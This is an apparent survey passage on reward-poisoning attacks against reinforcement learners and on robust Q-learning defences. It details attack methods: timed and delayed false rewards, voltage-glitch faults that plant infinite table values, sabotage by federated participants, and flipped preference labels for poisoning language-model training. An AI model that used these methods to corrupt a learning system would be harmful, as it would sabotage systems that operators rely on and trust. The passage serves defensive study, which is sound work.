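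In experiments on five control tasks, Sun and colleagues found that choosing when to attack did more damage than attacking random batches in almost all cases. Random changes to the rewards often had little effect and sometimes improved the learner's results. The researchers attribute this to the uncertainty of the environment, since an action that looks poor now may lead to a better outcome later.

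### Deep learners that train on stored data

An attacker who poisons a stored dataset can't influence which actions the learner tries. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the attacker is further constrained because modern offline learners are pessimistic. These learners avoid behaviour the data doesn't cover, since its estimated value may be badly wrong. The attacker can therefore only steer the learner toward a poor policy that the data already supports.

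Their attack searches for good and bad policies covered by the data, then changes the rewards so that the bad ones seem good and the good ones seem bad. Suppose the attacker wants the learned policy's true value to be below V. The attack succeeds if, under the false rewards, at least one covered policy with a true value below V beats every covered policy with a true value of V or more, by a margin greater than the learner's optimisation error. If that error is zero, this condition is also necessary.

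The condition also implies that if every policy the data supports is good, a learner that stays within the data will end up with a good policy whatever the rewards are. This limit doesn't apply to the attack by Ma and colleagues on stored logs, because it assumes a log that contains every state-action pair and a learner that looks for the best policy overall.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on three pessimistic algorithms using D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They report that it worked in most cases within a limited budget and was much more effective than reversing the signs of randomly chosen rewards.

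### Why the results are hard to compare

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Limits on the falsification | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The learner's algorithm | Number of batches, and typical change within a batch | Average reward during training, or share of target actions |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | The possible states and actions | Number of steps, largest single change, and total per episode | True score of the best policy found at any time |
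| Xu and Singh | The possible states and actions | Largest single change and total change | Average distance from the target actions |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | The dataset | Largest single change and total change | True value of the learned policy |

These measures can rank the same attack differently. An attack that ruins most of training but lets the learner find one good policy would look strong by average reward and weak by best policy. The best-policy score may understate the harm, because a learner that sees only false rewards may not know which of its policies was good.

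In 2022, Xu and colleagues ran one direct comparison of two attacks on PPO, a policy-gradient learner, controlling a simulated swimming robot. They used Sun and colleagues' code, constraints and measure of success. The unpoisoned learner averaged 30.1 points per episode during training. Sun and colleagues' black-box attack reduced this to 25.5, and an attack that punished a random policy's actions reduced it to 14.8. The second attack took about two minutes to compute, compared with nearly two hours for the first.

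Xu and colleagues lowered the average to −2.2 by penalizing the actions of an expert policy. This attack requires a well-trained policy, so the attacker already knows something about the task. The comparison covers one learner on one task, and neither it nor the Hopper scores measure how much damage the same budget would do to a DQN.

### True rewards at the wrong time

An attacker may be able to disrupt Q-learning without changing the value of any reward. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each task on a robot's computer runs. If a reward is computed late, it may arrive with a later action. The Q-learning update combines whatever reward has arrived with the current state and action, so it credits the wrong action.

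The effect depends on how late the rewards arrive. If every reward in the drone problem arrives one step late, the learner records a 1 whenever it starts a step near the destination and a 0 whenever it starts far away. Its Q-values converge to 9 for advancing when far, 8.1 for holding when far, 10 for holding when near and 9.1 for overshooting. The best actions don't change, because the drone's current state is enough to tell what reward its last step earned.

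A delay of two steps prevents the drone from learning which action is better. Suppose the drone explores with a fixed policy that takes the right action 95% of the time in either state. The reward it records now depends only on where it was one step ago, which is independent of its current state and action. Every Q-table entry therefore receives an average reward of 0.95 and converges to 9.5, so the two actions tie in both states.

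Sarkar and colleagues' attacker stores recent rewards for a limited number of steps and chooses which one to release next, rather than using a fixed delay. If the drone advances to its destination and then overshoots, the attacker can swap the two rewards, so that advancing seems to earn 0 and overshooting 1. Both rewards are genuine, so a check on the range of rewards doesn't detect the swap.

The attacker can read the learner's memory, including its current Q-network, but can't write to it. The attacker trains a second deep Q-network to choose which reward to release. Because the real effect of a choice is known only at the end of training, the attacker scores each choice by how it would change the learner's Q-values in the next update.

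On the Atari games Pong and Breakout, the attacks were extremely effective at reducing the learner's score, and even simple delay strategies worked well. Getting the learner to take actions chosen by the attacker was harder, though the attacks still often succeeded. One likely reason is that the attacker can give only rewards the learner has recently earned. A drone that has learned to stay far from its destination earns only zeros, so the attacker has no 1s to reward it for staying there.

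Sarkar and colleagues also tested a basic safeguard in which the learner uses secure time stamps to reject rewards that arrive out of order. This limits the attacker to dropping rewards or shifting them later in the sequence, but the attacks remained nearly as effective. Checking the order doesn't establish which step a reward belongs to, but a learner could catch shifted rewards by comparing each time stamp with the time of the action it is about to update.

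## Tests on hardware, radio networks and shared or human-labelled training

False rewards can arise inside the chip that runs the learner, as well as in a sensor or on a network. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, 2026) ran Q-learning on a microcontroller and subjected it to voltage glitches, which briefly disrupt the power supply, and clock glitches, which disrupt the signal that times each instruction. Either can make a processor skip an instruction or compute a wrong number.

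The learner had to cross FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, some of them holes. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. Its step size was 0.7 and its discount factor was 0.9. The attacker needs physical access to the device and detailed knowledge of its code. In the experiments, the program also signalled when each targeted step began, which an ordinary device would not do.

### Faults in the reward, the choice of action and the update

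The learner looks up its reward in a stored list. Voltage glitches changed the number it read, most often to about 2.123, but sometimes to a value below −10³⁷ or to NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result. The list itself stayed intact, so each glitch falsified the reward for a single update. Clock glitches had no effect on this step.

A single false reward can still change the policy. If the learner reads a reward of 2.123 instead of 0, the Q-table entry rises by 0.7 × 2.123 ≈ 1.49. No entry learned from true rewards exceeds 1 on this grid, so the action becomes the best in its state. The learner then takes that action and corrects the mistake. Each update with a true reward keeps only 30% of the old entry, so five more visits reduce the error to below 0.004 if the next state's values are correct. A reward of −10³⁷ does more lasting harm, because it takes about 75 such updates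 to bring the error below 0.01 and the learner now takes the action only when it explores at random.

Glitches also interfered with exploration. With the most reliable voltage setting, the learner took its preferred action instead of a random one in 17 of 20 attempts. Clock glitches could force either choice. Such faults do not alter the rewards, but they can violate the convergence theorem's exploration condition. Slooff and colleagues did not measure the effect on the learned policy.

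Faults during the update wrote wrong values directly into the Q-table, some too high or too low and others infinite or NaN. After training, glitches could also make the learner take a wrong action while its table was still correct. Nine of the 37 voltage settings that the researchers examined closely made the learner move up in at least 92% of the attempts that did not crash the chip. This second attack works only while the glitches continue.

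### Why one invalid number can ruin a table

Honest updates can't remove an infinite error the way they gradually remove a finite one, because 30% of an infinite entry is still infinite, and any sum that includes NaN is NaN. The earlier result that an attack's effect fades once the attack stops assumes finite rewards and a finite table, so it doesn't apply here.

Whether the damage spreads depends on how the program finds the best action in the next state:

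- Positive infinity is always the highest entry, so any action that leads to that state gets an infinite target at its next update.
- Negative infinity is never the highest unless every action in the state has it. The learner avoids the action, and other entries are usually unaffected.
- NaN spreads only from the first action on the list, which is "left" in this program. The program takes "left" as its provisional best and replaces it if another action has a higher value. Every comparison with NaN comes out false, so a NaN for "left" stays in place as the state's best value. A NaN for any other action never replaces the provisional best.

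Slooff and colleagues measured the effect of an infinite table entry on a simulated traffic-light controller. The controller chooses between two signal phases every five seconds and keeps learning while it runs. Its table has 512 entries, one for each combination of queue lengths and phase. The researchers glitched the update until one entry became positive infinity, then stopped.

The accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the average queue grew from 7 vehicles to 35. The controller did not recover in 100 episodes, and the three repetitions gave consistent results. Corrupting about 20 entries, or 4% of the table, was enough to cause this because those entries belonged to the states that a gridlocked junction keeps returning to.

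This attack targeted the update rather than the reward. The simulator computes the reward and sends it to the chip, so there was no reward lookup to disturb. But if a controller accepted one infinite reward over that link, the update arithmetic would produce the same infinite entry. The damage would be permanent, even though the corruption fraction would be almost zero over a long run.

### "Robust" and "resilient" Q-learning

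One of the variants tested is called robust Q-learning, but the name refers to uncertainty about transitions. The learner assumes that, with some probability R, the environment will send it to the worst possible state. Its target is

$$r + \gamma\Bigl[(1-R)\max_b Q(s',b) + R\,\min_{x}\max_b Q(x,b)\Bigr],$$

where x ranges over all states. With R = 0.2, as in the experiments, the worst state gets a fifth of the weight. The reward r enters as it does in ordinary Q-learning, so a false reward moves the entry by the same amount. The rule is still a contraction, and consistently adding Δ to every reward still raises the limiting table by Δ/(1−γ). Caution about where an action leads gives no protection against lies about what it earned.

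The glitches confirmed that this variant does not protect against hardware faults either. They left infinite and invalid numbers in its table, as well as finite ones of up to about 10³⁸. Taking the minimum over all states also creates a new risk, because a state whose actions all had a value of negative infinity would affect every later update in the table. Slooff and colleagues did not test whether corruption spreads faster as a result.

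The "resilient" variant stores three copies of the Q-table. It chooses actions by majority vote, and after each update it compares the three new entries and overwrites one that disagrees with the other two. This corrects a fault in a single copy. But the program reads the reward once and uses it to update all three copies, so a reward of 2.123 produces the same wrong entry in each, and the vote cannot detect the error. Slooff and colleagues inferred this from the code and did not test it on the chip. An invalid reward would also reach all three copies, but the vote would then reset the entry to 0.

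| Variant | Finite false reward | Fault during the update | Wrong action from a correct table | Time per learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Enters the table | Can leave infinite or invalid entries | Voltage and clock glitches can force one | 1 |
| "Robust" | Enters the table | Can leave infinite or invalid entries | Voltage and clock glitches can force one | About 7.5 times |
| "Resilient" | Enters all three copies | Vote corrects a single faulty copy | Voltage glitches can, less consistently | About 3 times |

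The robust variant's time includes the separate step in which this program recalculates every state's value. It also takes 2.7 times as long to choose an action and needs 768 bytes for its table instead of 256, but the program grows by only 6.6%. The extra time and memory hardly matter for a slow traffic light.

In 58 of 21,150 training runs with glitches, the resilient variant still ended with an altered table. The researchers also glitched 200 updates on the traffic-light controller. The vote corrected all 72 resulting faults, and the other 128 glitches halted the device. An attacker could therefore still stop the lights, though a halted controller is easier to notice than one that has learned to create queues. The researchers did not attack the voting step on this controller or measure traffic during the attack.

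A safeguard with less overhead would be to reject infinite and invalid numbers before they enter the table. Slooff and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and they note that a glitch could disturb the check. The check would also miss finite errors. On FrozenLake, checking that every reward is either 0 or 1 would also catch the reward of 2.123, but few tasks have such a simple reward.

When a learner approximates Q-values instead of storing them in a table, one faulty weight can affect many states. In simulations, Slooff and colleagues inserted false values into the weights of linear Q-learners and gave them 600 episodes to recover. A learner with a separate weight for each state and action recovered from all 23 finite faults that had changed its policy. One with eight shared features recovered from only 26 of 56, although its map and step size were also different. Together, the linear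 learners recovered from only 10 of the 84 infinite or invalid weights that had changed their policies. In a small deep Q-network, a glitch during a single training step could turn all 340 weights into NaN.

### A radio network that punishes good performance

In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulated reward poisoning in a radio network where unlicensed users share a frequency band with licensed ones and must limit their interference. Obstacles block the direct path, so the transmitter bounces its signal off a panel of adjustable reflectors. A learner controls the transmitter's beam and the reflectors, and its reward is essentially the unlicensed users' total data rate. The researchers argue that such networks are exposed to reward poisoning because an attacker can hijack the feedback link or a device can misbehave.

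The attacker leaves the rewards alone until the learner's recent performance exceeds a threshold, then reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. A strong enough attack makes good settings appear worse than mediocre ones, so the learner sees the highest rewards if it stays below the threshold. This fits the finding that higher thresholds did less damage, because the attacker intervened less often and the learner could improve further before the attacker intervened.

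With a threshold of 1.8, scaling the rewards down hurt the learner more than reversing them. Tashman and Cherkaoui say this is because scaling steadily reduces the rewards. That explanation is incomplete, since reversing a positive reward lowers it more than scaling it down does. Reversal may have driven the learner back below the threshold sooner, which would have ended the attack, but the study doesn't test this.

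The proposed defence first clips each reward to between −2 and 2. It then discards any reward that lies too many standard deviations from the average of recently accepted ones. The initial average comes from ten rewards at the start of training, which are assumed to be genuine. Tashman and Cherkaoui tested the defence against reversed rewards with a threshold of 0.5. The learner settled on a poor policy without the defence. Adding it made the data rate higher and steadier, and a strict cut-off of one standard deviation did not hold back learning. The study reports learning curves averaged over ten runs but doesn't quantify the loss or how much of it the defence recovered.

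Reversed rewards are also easier to detect than scaled ones, because a data rate is never negative. Suppose recent rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the filter accepts anything within two standard deviations, from 1.1 to 1.9. If the attacker reverses a reward of 1.6, the filter discards the resulting −1.6. If the attacker scales it by 0.7, the result is 1.12, which the filter accepts. That false value then lowers the average with which the filter compares later rewards. The study reports no test of the defence against scaling, although scaling did more damage in one comparison.

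Discarding a false reward doesn't recover the true one. The attacker intervenes only when the learner is doing well, so the filter discards experience of the best settings. The study's learner improved despite this, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that it always will, because the theorem doesn't cover SAC, the deep learner used in the study, and the study's discount factor of 1 makes the bound Δ/(1−γ) infinite.

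### One poisoned participant among many

In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send their updates to a server, which combines them and returns the result. Participants benefit from each other's experience without sharing their records, but this also means the server can't check the rewards behind an update.

If the server averages the updates, one participant can mislead the rest. Suppose ten drones with the problem described earlier share one Q-table, and the server averages their targets for each entry. To make the whole fleet fly back and forth across the destination, an attacker must lower the average reward for holding near it from 1 to below 0.474. If nine drones report 1, the tenth must report less than −4.26. With more honest drones, the attack still works if the false reward is negative enough.

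Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward poisoning on policy-gradient learners whose updates were averaged by a server. The attacker falsified one participant's rewards without knowing the environment. At each training step, it calculated the direction of change in the rewards that would most reduce that participant's own training objective, then made a change of limited total size in that direction.

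Some of these learners also send the server a critic, a model that estimates the value of each state. In this case, the attacker trained a private critic on the true rewards to plan the attack, and a public one on the false rewards to send to the server. Without the private critic, the attacker would lose its accurate estimates each time the server replaced its critic with the shared one.

With a small budget, one poisoned participant could harm systems of up to three or four participants, depending on the task, and with 100 times that budget it could harm a system of 100. The drone fleet showed the same trade-off. When several participants were poisoned, the effect stayed about the same as long as their share of the total did. A defence that gave less weight to unreliable participants reduced the damage in three simpler tasks but failed in HalfCheetah, the hardest.

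A malicious participant can attack without training on false rewards. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes corrupting the local training data from sending the server a specially constructed update. A server that tolerates arbitrary updates is therefore also protected against false rewards, which can affect it only through the update the participant sends.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, simulated Q-learning with 1,000 participants in an environment with ten states, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5. Each corrupt participant added 10,000 to what it sent. Simple averaging produced large errors even when only 1% of participants were corrupt. The earlier theory explains the size of these errors, since corrupting 1% of participants raises the average target by 100. This moves the limiting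 Q-table by 100/(1−0.5) = 200, although no true Q-value exceeds 2.

Their alternative keeps the shared table fixed while each participant averages many samples of the target for every entry. The server then combines the results with a form of median, which a few extreme values can't drag away, and updates the table once. With M participants and T samples each, the error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt T}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}+\sqrt\varepsilon\right),$$

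where ε is the share of corrupt participants, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error goes to zero as T grows. As the honest participants collect more data, their estimates move closer together, and a corrupt minority has less room to shift the median without standing out. A single learner that receives false rewards at random has no such honest majority of separate records to compare, so its error may not vanish.

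The proof requires fewer than one participant in 16 to be corrupt, but in the simulation the method still kept the table near $Q^*$ with one in ten corrupt, and the error shrank as the number of participants grew. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, extended the approach to participants that update only the entries they visit. By discarding extreme values differently, they reduced the corruption term from √ε to roughly ε, a tenfold improvement when 1% of participants are corrupt. They also proved that no method can do better than order ε/((1−γ)√T) in general, even if the server sees every participant's raw rewards.

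Maity and Mitra require an honest majority among the participants that can observe each state-action pair. An honest majority overall isn't enough if participants visit different parts of the environment. For example, if the only drones that visit a particular place are compromised, the server has no true rewards from there to compare with theirs.

The experiments on chips, radio networks and federated learners all took place in laboratories or simulations, and none of the studies described so far documents an attack on a deployed Q-learning system. The closest real incident that Ma, Etesami and Rathi cite happened in 2016, when a small group of Twitter users led a chatbot into making racist and misogynistic remarks. They don't say that the chatbot used Q-learning.

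### Flipped labels in training from human preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. An attacker who flips a label makes the worse response count as the better one, much as a false reward makes a bad action look good. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a method that trains directly on such labels. For a simple class of models, each flip changes the gradient of the training objective by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned. The attacker must therefore find a set of labels whose combined effect makes the target policy optimal, and the paper gives a minimum number of flips. The Q-learning theorems do not carry over directly, because the method has no table of values and no Bellman equation to pass an error from one state to another. A label also has only two possible values, so an attacker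 can't change it by a small amount Δ.

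## Q-learning variants that filter out corrupted rewards

Ordinary Q-learning uses each reward as it arrives and then forgets it, so a few false rewards of enormous size can move its limit by any amount. A learner that keeps its past rewards can compare them with one another first. In 2024, Maity and Mitra built a version of Q-learning on this idea, and they extended it in September 2025 and again in July 2026. All three algorithms store the rewards received for each state-action pair and estimate their mean in a way that a few extreme values can't upset. The estimate $\hat r$ then replaces the latest reward in the update:

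$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

### Clipping the extremes

The estimator is a trimmed mean that Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson published in 2021. It splits the stored rewards into two halves and uses the first half to set a low and a high cut-off. It then replaces any value in the second half that falls outside the cut-offs with the nearer cut-off, and averages that half.

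Suppose the drone has held its position near the destination 20 times. The uncorrupted reward averages 1, with some GPS noise, but an attacker has replaced two of the 20 rewards with −300. The cut-offs are the second and eighth values of the first half.

| Rewards | Sorted values |
|---|---|
| First half | −300, **0.8**, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, **1.1**, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Second half | −300, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 |
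| Second half after clipping | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |

The plain average of all 20 rewards is −29.1, while the trimmed mean is 0.97. The trimmed mean would be the same if the false rewards were −3 or minus infinity. A single infinite reward, which would permanently ruin an ordinary Q-table, therefore does no harm here. An invalid number (NaN) still could, because it can't be sorted with the other rewards.

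One more false reward in the first half would make this filter fail. If −300 also replaced the 0.8, the second-lowest value would be −300, so the filter would clip nothing from below and the estimate would be −29.1. Using the filter therefore requires a rough advance estimate of how many rewards will be false.

For M stored rewards, a corruption fraction ε and a permitted failure probability δ, the 2024 algorithm sets

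$$\zeta = 8\varepsilon + \frac{24\ln(4/\delta)}{M}$$

and takes as cut-offs the values ranked ζM/2 and (1−ζ)M/2 in the first half. It thus clips a share of about ζ at each end. The low cut-off lies below the high one only if ζ is less than one half, so ε must be below 1/16. The condition also sets a minimum sample size. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula needs at least 343 rewards for a single state-action pair. The theorem's own stated minimum, 2 ln(4/δ), would be only 12.

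With enough data, the estimate satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1−δ, where R is the true mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of the honest rewards and C is a constant:

$$|\hat r - R| \le C\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but the first doesn't. The size of the false rewards appears nowhere in the bound.

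In the 2025 paper, Maity and Mitra assume that each reward is false with probability ε, independently of the others. The number of false rewards can then exceed εM by chance, so the algorithm clips more. The first term of ζ becomes 12ε, and the minimum in the example above rises to about 2,400 rewards. The paper's theorems allow any ε below one half, but the printed formula gives usable cut-offs only if ε is below 1/24, or about 4%.

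Clipping also introduces errors when there is no attack. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 once in every 200 tries and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.5. A filter set for ε = 0.01 clips at least the top 8% of values, including every reward of 100. Its estimate is therefore 0, while ordinary Q-learning would eventually learn the correct value.

### A threshold for implausible estimates

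The trimmed mean can fail if it has too few rewards or if the sample is unlucky. One bad failure could put a huge number into the Q-table, so the algorithms also check each estimate against a threshold. In the 2024 version, where r̄ is the largest possible honest reward, the threshold is 2r̄ for the first few iterations and after that

$$G_t = C\bar r\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta_1)}{t}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)+\bar r.$$

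The threshold Gₜ is the largest possible mean of the uncorrupted rewards plus the estimator's margin of error, which shrinks as the number of iterations t grows. If an estimate lies outside the range from −Gₜ to Gₜ, the algorithm moves it to the nearer end. The failure probability for each estimate, δ₁, is the overall δ divided by twice the number of estimates in the whole run, so that all the error bounds are likely to hold at once.

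The 2025 algorithm, called Robust Async-Q, replaces an implausible estimate with 0. It also treats every reward as 0 during a burn-in period, until the learner has probably visited every state-action pair often enough. In a million-step run with a 1% failure probability, the burn-in lasts about 5,100 steps if the drone visits its four pairs equally often. With 250 equally visited pairs, it lasts about 357,000 steps, more than a third of the run.

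The threshold is loose in practice. Maity and Mitra use C ≈ 100 in their experiments. If the mean rewards and the noise are both bounded by 1 and ε is 0.01, the drone's threshold falls from about 26 after the burn-in to about 12 at the end of the run, still far above any uncorrupted mean reward. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the trimmed mean. The threshold matters more for the proof, which requires a bound on the Q-table that holds even when the estimator fails.

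### From a simulator to a single run

The 2024 algorithm assumes a simulator that supplies a reward and a next state for every state-action pair at every iteration. The attacker knows the environment and sees all the data. It may replace all the rewards in any iteration it chooses, as long as the corrupted iterations never exceed a share ε of those so far. After T iterations, ignoring constants and logarithms, the largest error in the Q-table is at most about

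$$\frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\bar r\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the usual error of Q-learning without an attack, and it halves with four times as much data. The second term does not shrink with more data. It is of order ε in the paper's abstract, but of order √ε in the theorem.

The proof splits the error into three parts. The first comes from the initial Q-table, and the contraction of the Bellman operator shrinks it to 1/T of its original size. The second is the noise from sampling next states, which tends to cancel out over time. The third comes from errors in the reward estimates. If the estimates are off by at most b, the contraction limits the resulting error in the Q-table to b/(1−γ). The multiplier 1/(1−γ) is the same as for a consistent attack.

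These results use a constant step size, ln T/((1−γ)T), which the learner must set in advance from the planned run length T. They therefore bound the error after T steps, whereas the classical theorem describes convergence in the limit.

Most learners have no simulator and see only one state-action pair at a time. Robust Async-Q covers this case, first for pairs drawn independently at each step and then for pairs from a single continuous run, in which each state depends on the one before. Let λ be the share of steps on which the learner visits its least-visited pair.

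To deal with this dependence, the algorithm uses only every τ-th record, where τ is the environment's mixing time multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps it takes until the learner's state barely depends on where it started. If the mixing time is five steps, a run of a million steps with a 1% failure probability gives τ = 140. The learner then discards 139 of every 140 records, which increases the sampling error by a factor of about 12.

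The 2024 and 2025 algorithms both handle heavy-tailed uncorrupted rewards, which include occasional extreme values, as long as their variance is finite. The 2024 version needs upper bounds on the rewards' means and variances, but a variant of Robust Async-Q doesn't. Maity and Mitra replace the unknown bound in the threshold with tᵖ, where t is the time step and p is a fixed whole number. With p = 5, this exceeds a true bound of 1,000 by the fourth step.

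However, that threshold grows. By step 1,000 it is above 10¹⁵, so it will hardly ever reject anything. If the estimator failed, the table could take in an enormous value, and the standard inequality for bounding noise would give a useless result because it depends on the worst case. Maity and Mitra instead use a 1987 inequality by Eli Shamir and Joel Spencer, which combines a crude bound that always holds with a much tighter one that almost always holds. The learner still has to know λ, the mixing time, and an upper bound on ε.

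### Updating in batches

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) presents a third algorithm, BR-Async-Q, which also handles false reports of the next state. It divides the run into epochs and keeps the Q-table fixed during each one. For every state-action pair, it collects a list of rewards and a list of the best Q-values in the reported next states. At the end of the epoch, it takes the trimmed mean of the rewards and the average of the Q-values, then updates the whole table once. The prescribed step size is about one half, so the method resembles value iteration with estimated rewards and transitions.

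False next states do less damage than false rewards because they can only direct the learner to values already in its table. They contribute an error of order ε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the share of false next states. The algorithm clips the table values to a known range before averaging them, but the proof shows that they always stay within that range, so a plain average would work too.

The analysis assumes that each step starts from an independently drawn state, which the learner always observes correctly. Maity and Mitra say the analysis extends to a single continuous run. But in such a run, the true next state would appear as the starting state of the following record, and the learner could use it to correct a false report.

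The following table compares the bounds when only rewards are false. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the rewards.

| Algorithm | Data | Sampling error | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | Every pair at each iteration | 1/((1−γ)^2.5 √T) | √ε/(1−γ) |
| Robust Async-Q | One independent pair per step | 1/(λ^1.5 (1−γ)^2.5 √T) | √ε/(λ(1−γ)) |
| Robust Async-Q | One continuous run | √τ/(λ^1.5 (1−γ)^2.5 √T) | √ε/(λ(1−γ)) |
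| BR-Async-Q | One independent pair per step | 1/(√λ (1−γ)^2.5 √T) | √ε/(1−γ) |

With 4,000 equally visited state-action pairs, rare visits multiply the sampling error term by about 253,000 in the bound for Robust Async-Q and by about 63 in the bound for BR-Async-Q.

The corruption term of Robust Async-Q also contains 1/λ, which suggests that an attack does more lasting harm when the learner rarely visits some state-action pairs. Maity and Mitra credit batching with removing this factor. However, the factor seems to come from the earlier proof, which adds the error in the reward estimate at every step, even though that error affects a table entry only when the learner updates it. Comparing the learner with an honest replay, as was done earlier for bounded attacks, gives a bound without λ. If every estimate is within b of the true mean, the table stays within b/(1−γ) of one trained on the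 exact means, however rarely the learner visits a pair. This condition fails during the burn-in, but the effect fades.

### Why some error is unavoidable

In 2024 Maity and Mitra conjectured that no algorithm could avoid an error of order √ε, and in 2025 they proved it for rewards with bounded variance. The proof uses two environments with different Q-values that look identical to the learner once the attacker has corrupted the rewards. Each has one state and one action. The table shows how often each reward occurs when ε is 0.01 and the standard deviation of honest rewards can be at most 1.

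| Reward | Honest rewards, first environment | Honest rewards, second environment | Observed rewards in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99% |
| −10 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

In the first environment, the attacker uses its 1% of rewards mostly to add −10s, and in the second mostly to add 10s. The true mean rewards are about 0.025 and −0.025, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the true Q-values are 0.25 and −0.25. The learner sees the same distribution in both cases, so however much data it collects, any value it settles on is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. In general, this error is at least σ√ε/(4(1−γ)), where ε is the fraction of rewards corrupted and σ is the permitted standard deviation.

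The proof concerns the accuracy of Q-values, but adding a second action with a known reward of 0 extends it to decisions. The learner can't determine which action is better, and a wrong choice reduces its reward by about 0.025 per step.

The argument assumes that uncorrupted rewards are occasionally very large, so corrupted rewards of the same size can be mistaken for them. If uncorrupted rewards can't be that large, a simpler filter works better.

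| What the learner knows about honest rewards | Filter | Lasting error in the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| The same action in the same state always earns the same reward | Median | None, if ε is below one half |
| They stay within a known range | Clip each reward to that range | Order ε |
| Only that their variance is finite | Trimmed mean | Order √ε |

Maity and Mitra point out the first case. The second follows from a result they later proved for averages of bounded values. That result also means the 2024 conjecture was too pessimistic for bounded rewards, which most of that paper assumes. In the drone problem, every reward lies between −3 and 1. If 1% of rewards are false and the learner clips each reward to this range, the mean reward for any action moves by at most 0.04, and no Q-value moves by more than 0.4. This is less than half the action gap, so the drone still learns the right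 policy.

### What the simulations tested

Maity and Mitra compared their 2025 and 2026 algorithms with ordinary Q-learning in simulated environments, averaging most of the results over 100 runs. The 2024 paper contains no simulations.

| Environment | False rewards | Share of rewards at risk that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 25 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.7 | Honest reward minus 10⁴ | 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% |
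| 50 states, 20 actions, γ = 0.9 | Honest reward minus 10⁵ | 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% |
| 100 states, 50 actions, γ = 0.9 | Honest reward minus 10ᵗ at step t | 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | Between −10 and −10⁹ for reaching the goal | 10%, 20% or 30% |
| CliffWalking | Between 10 and 10⁵ for falling off the cliff | 10%, 20% or 30% |
| Taxi | Between −10 and −10⁶ for delivering the passenger | 10%, 20% or 30% |
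| 100 states, 40 actions, γ = 0.5 (BR-Async-Q) | Honest reward minus 10⁶, with some random next states | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 20% |

In all of the environments, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the filtered versions came close to $Q^*$. The papers plot the errors without listing final values, but the theory can be used to estimate their scale. In the first environment, corrupting 1% of rewards lowers every mean reward by 100, which lowers every Q-value that ordinary Q-learning converges to by 100/(1−0.7) ≈ 333. The true Q-values are at most about 33.

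However, that attack lowers all the means equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The same is true of the second environment and of the reward attack on BR-Async-Q. Ordinary Q-learning could still choose badly during these runs, because rare rewards of −10,000 make its entries very noisy. But the size of the error in the table is a poor indicator of how much reward the learner would lose.

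The three named tasks are a better test because the attacker falsifies only one kind of event. In CliffWalking, a fall gives a reward of −100 and any other step gives −1. If one fall in ten gives 100,000 instead, the average reward for falling is 9,910, which gives ordinary Q-learning an incentive to step off the cliff. The total reward during training would then be misleadingly high. Maity and Mitra therefore paused learning at intervals and evaluated the current policy with uncorrupted rewards, for which the best possible score is about −13. The filtered learner's policy also did better than the ordinary learner's on this measure.

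In another test, Maity and Mitra added heavy-tailed noise, with a variance between 1 and 10, without corrupting the rewards. This noise alone made ordinary Q-learning perform considerably worse, while Robust Async-Q remained stable.

Many of these runs don't meet the theorems' conditions. On FrozenLake, the learner chose its actions partly from its current Q-table, but the theorems assume a fixed exploration policy. When 10% of the rewards are false, the printed clipping formula gives a ζ above 1, so it can't have produced the cut-offs in the three named tasks. It also can't have produced the cut-offs in the BR-Async-Q runs with 20% corruption.

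In the BR-Async-Q experiments, Maity and Mitra also used very short epochs, comparing lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps in an environment with 4,000 state-action pairs. For a 1% failure probability, the theorem would require epochs of about nine million steps. In 1,000 steps, a learner that visits one pair per step can reach at most a quarter of the pairs, and the algorithm sets the estimates for the others to 0. The simulations suggest that the method can work with much less data than the theorem requires, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee.

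### When a filtered table gives the right policy

As with a bounded attack, the learned policy is guaranteed to be correct only if the largest error in the Q-table is less than half the smallest action gap. None of the three papers checks whether its own bounds meet this condition.

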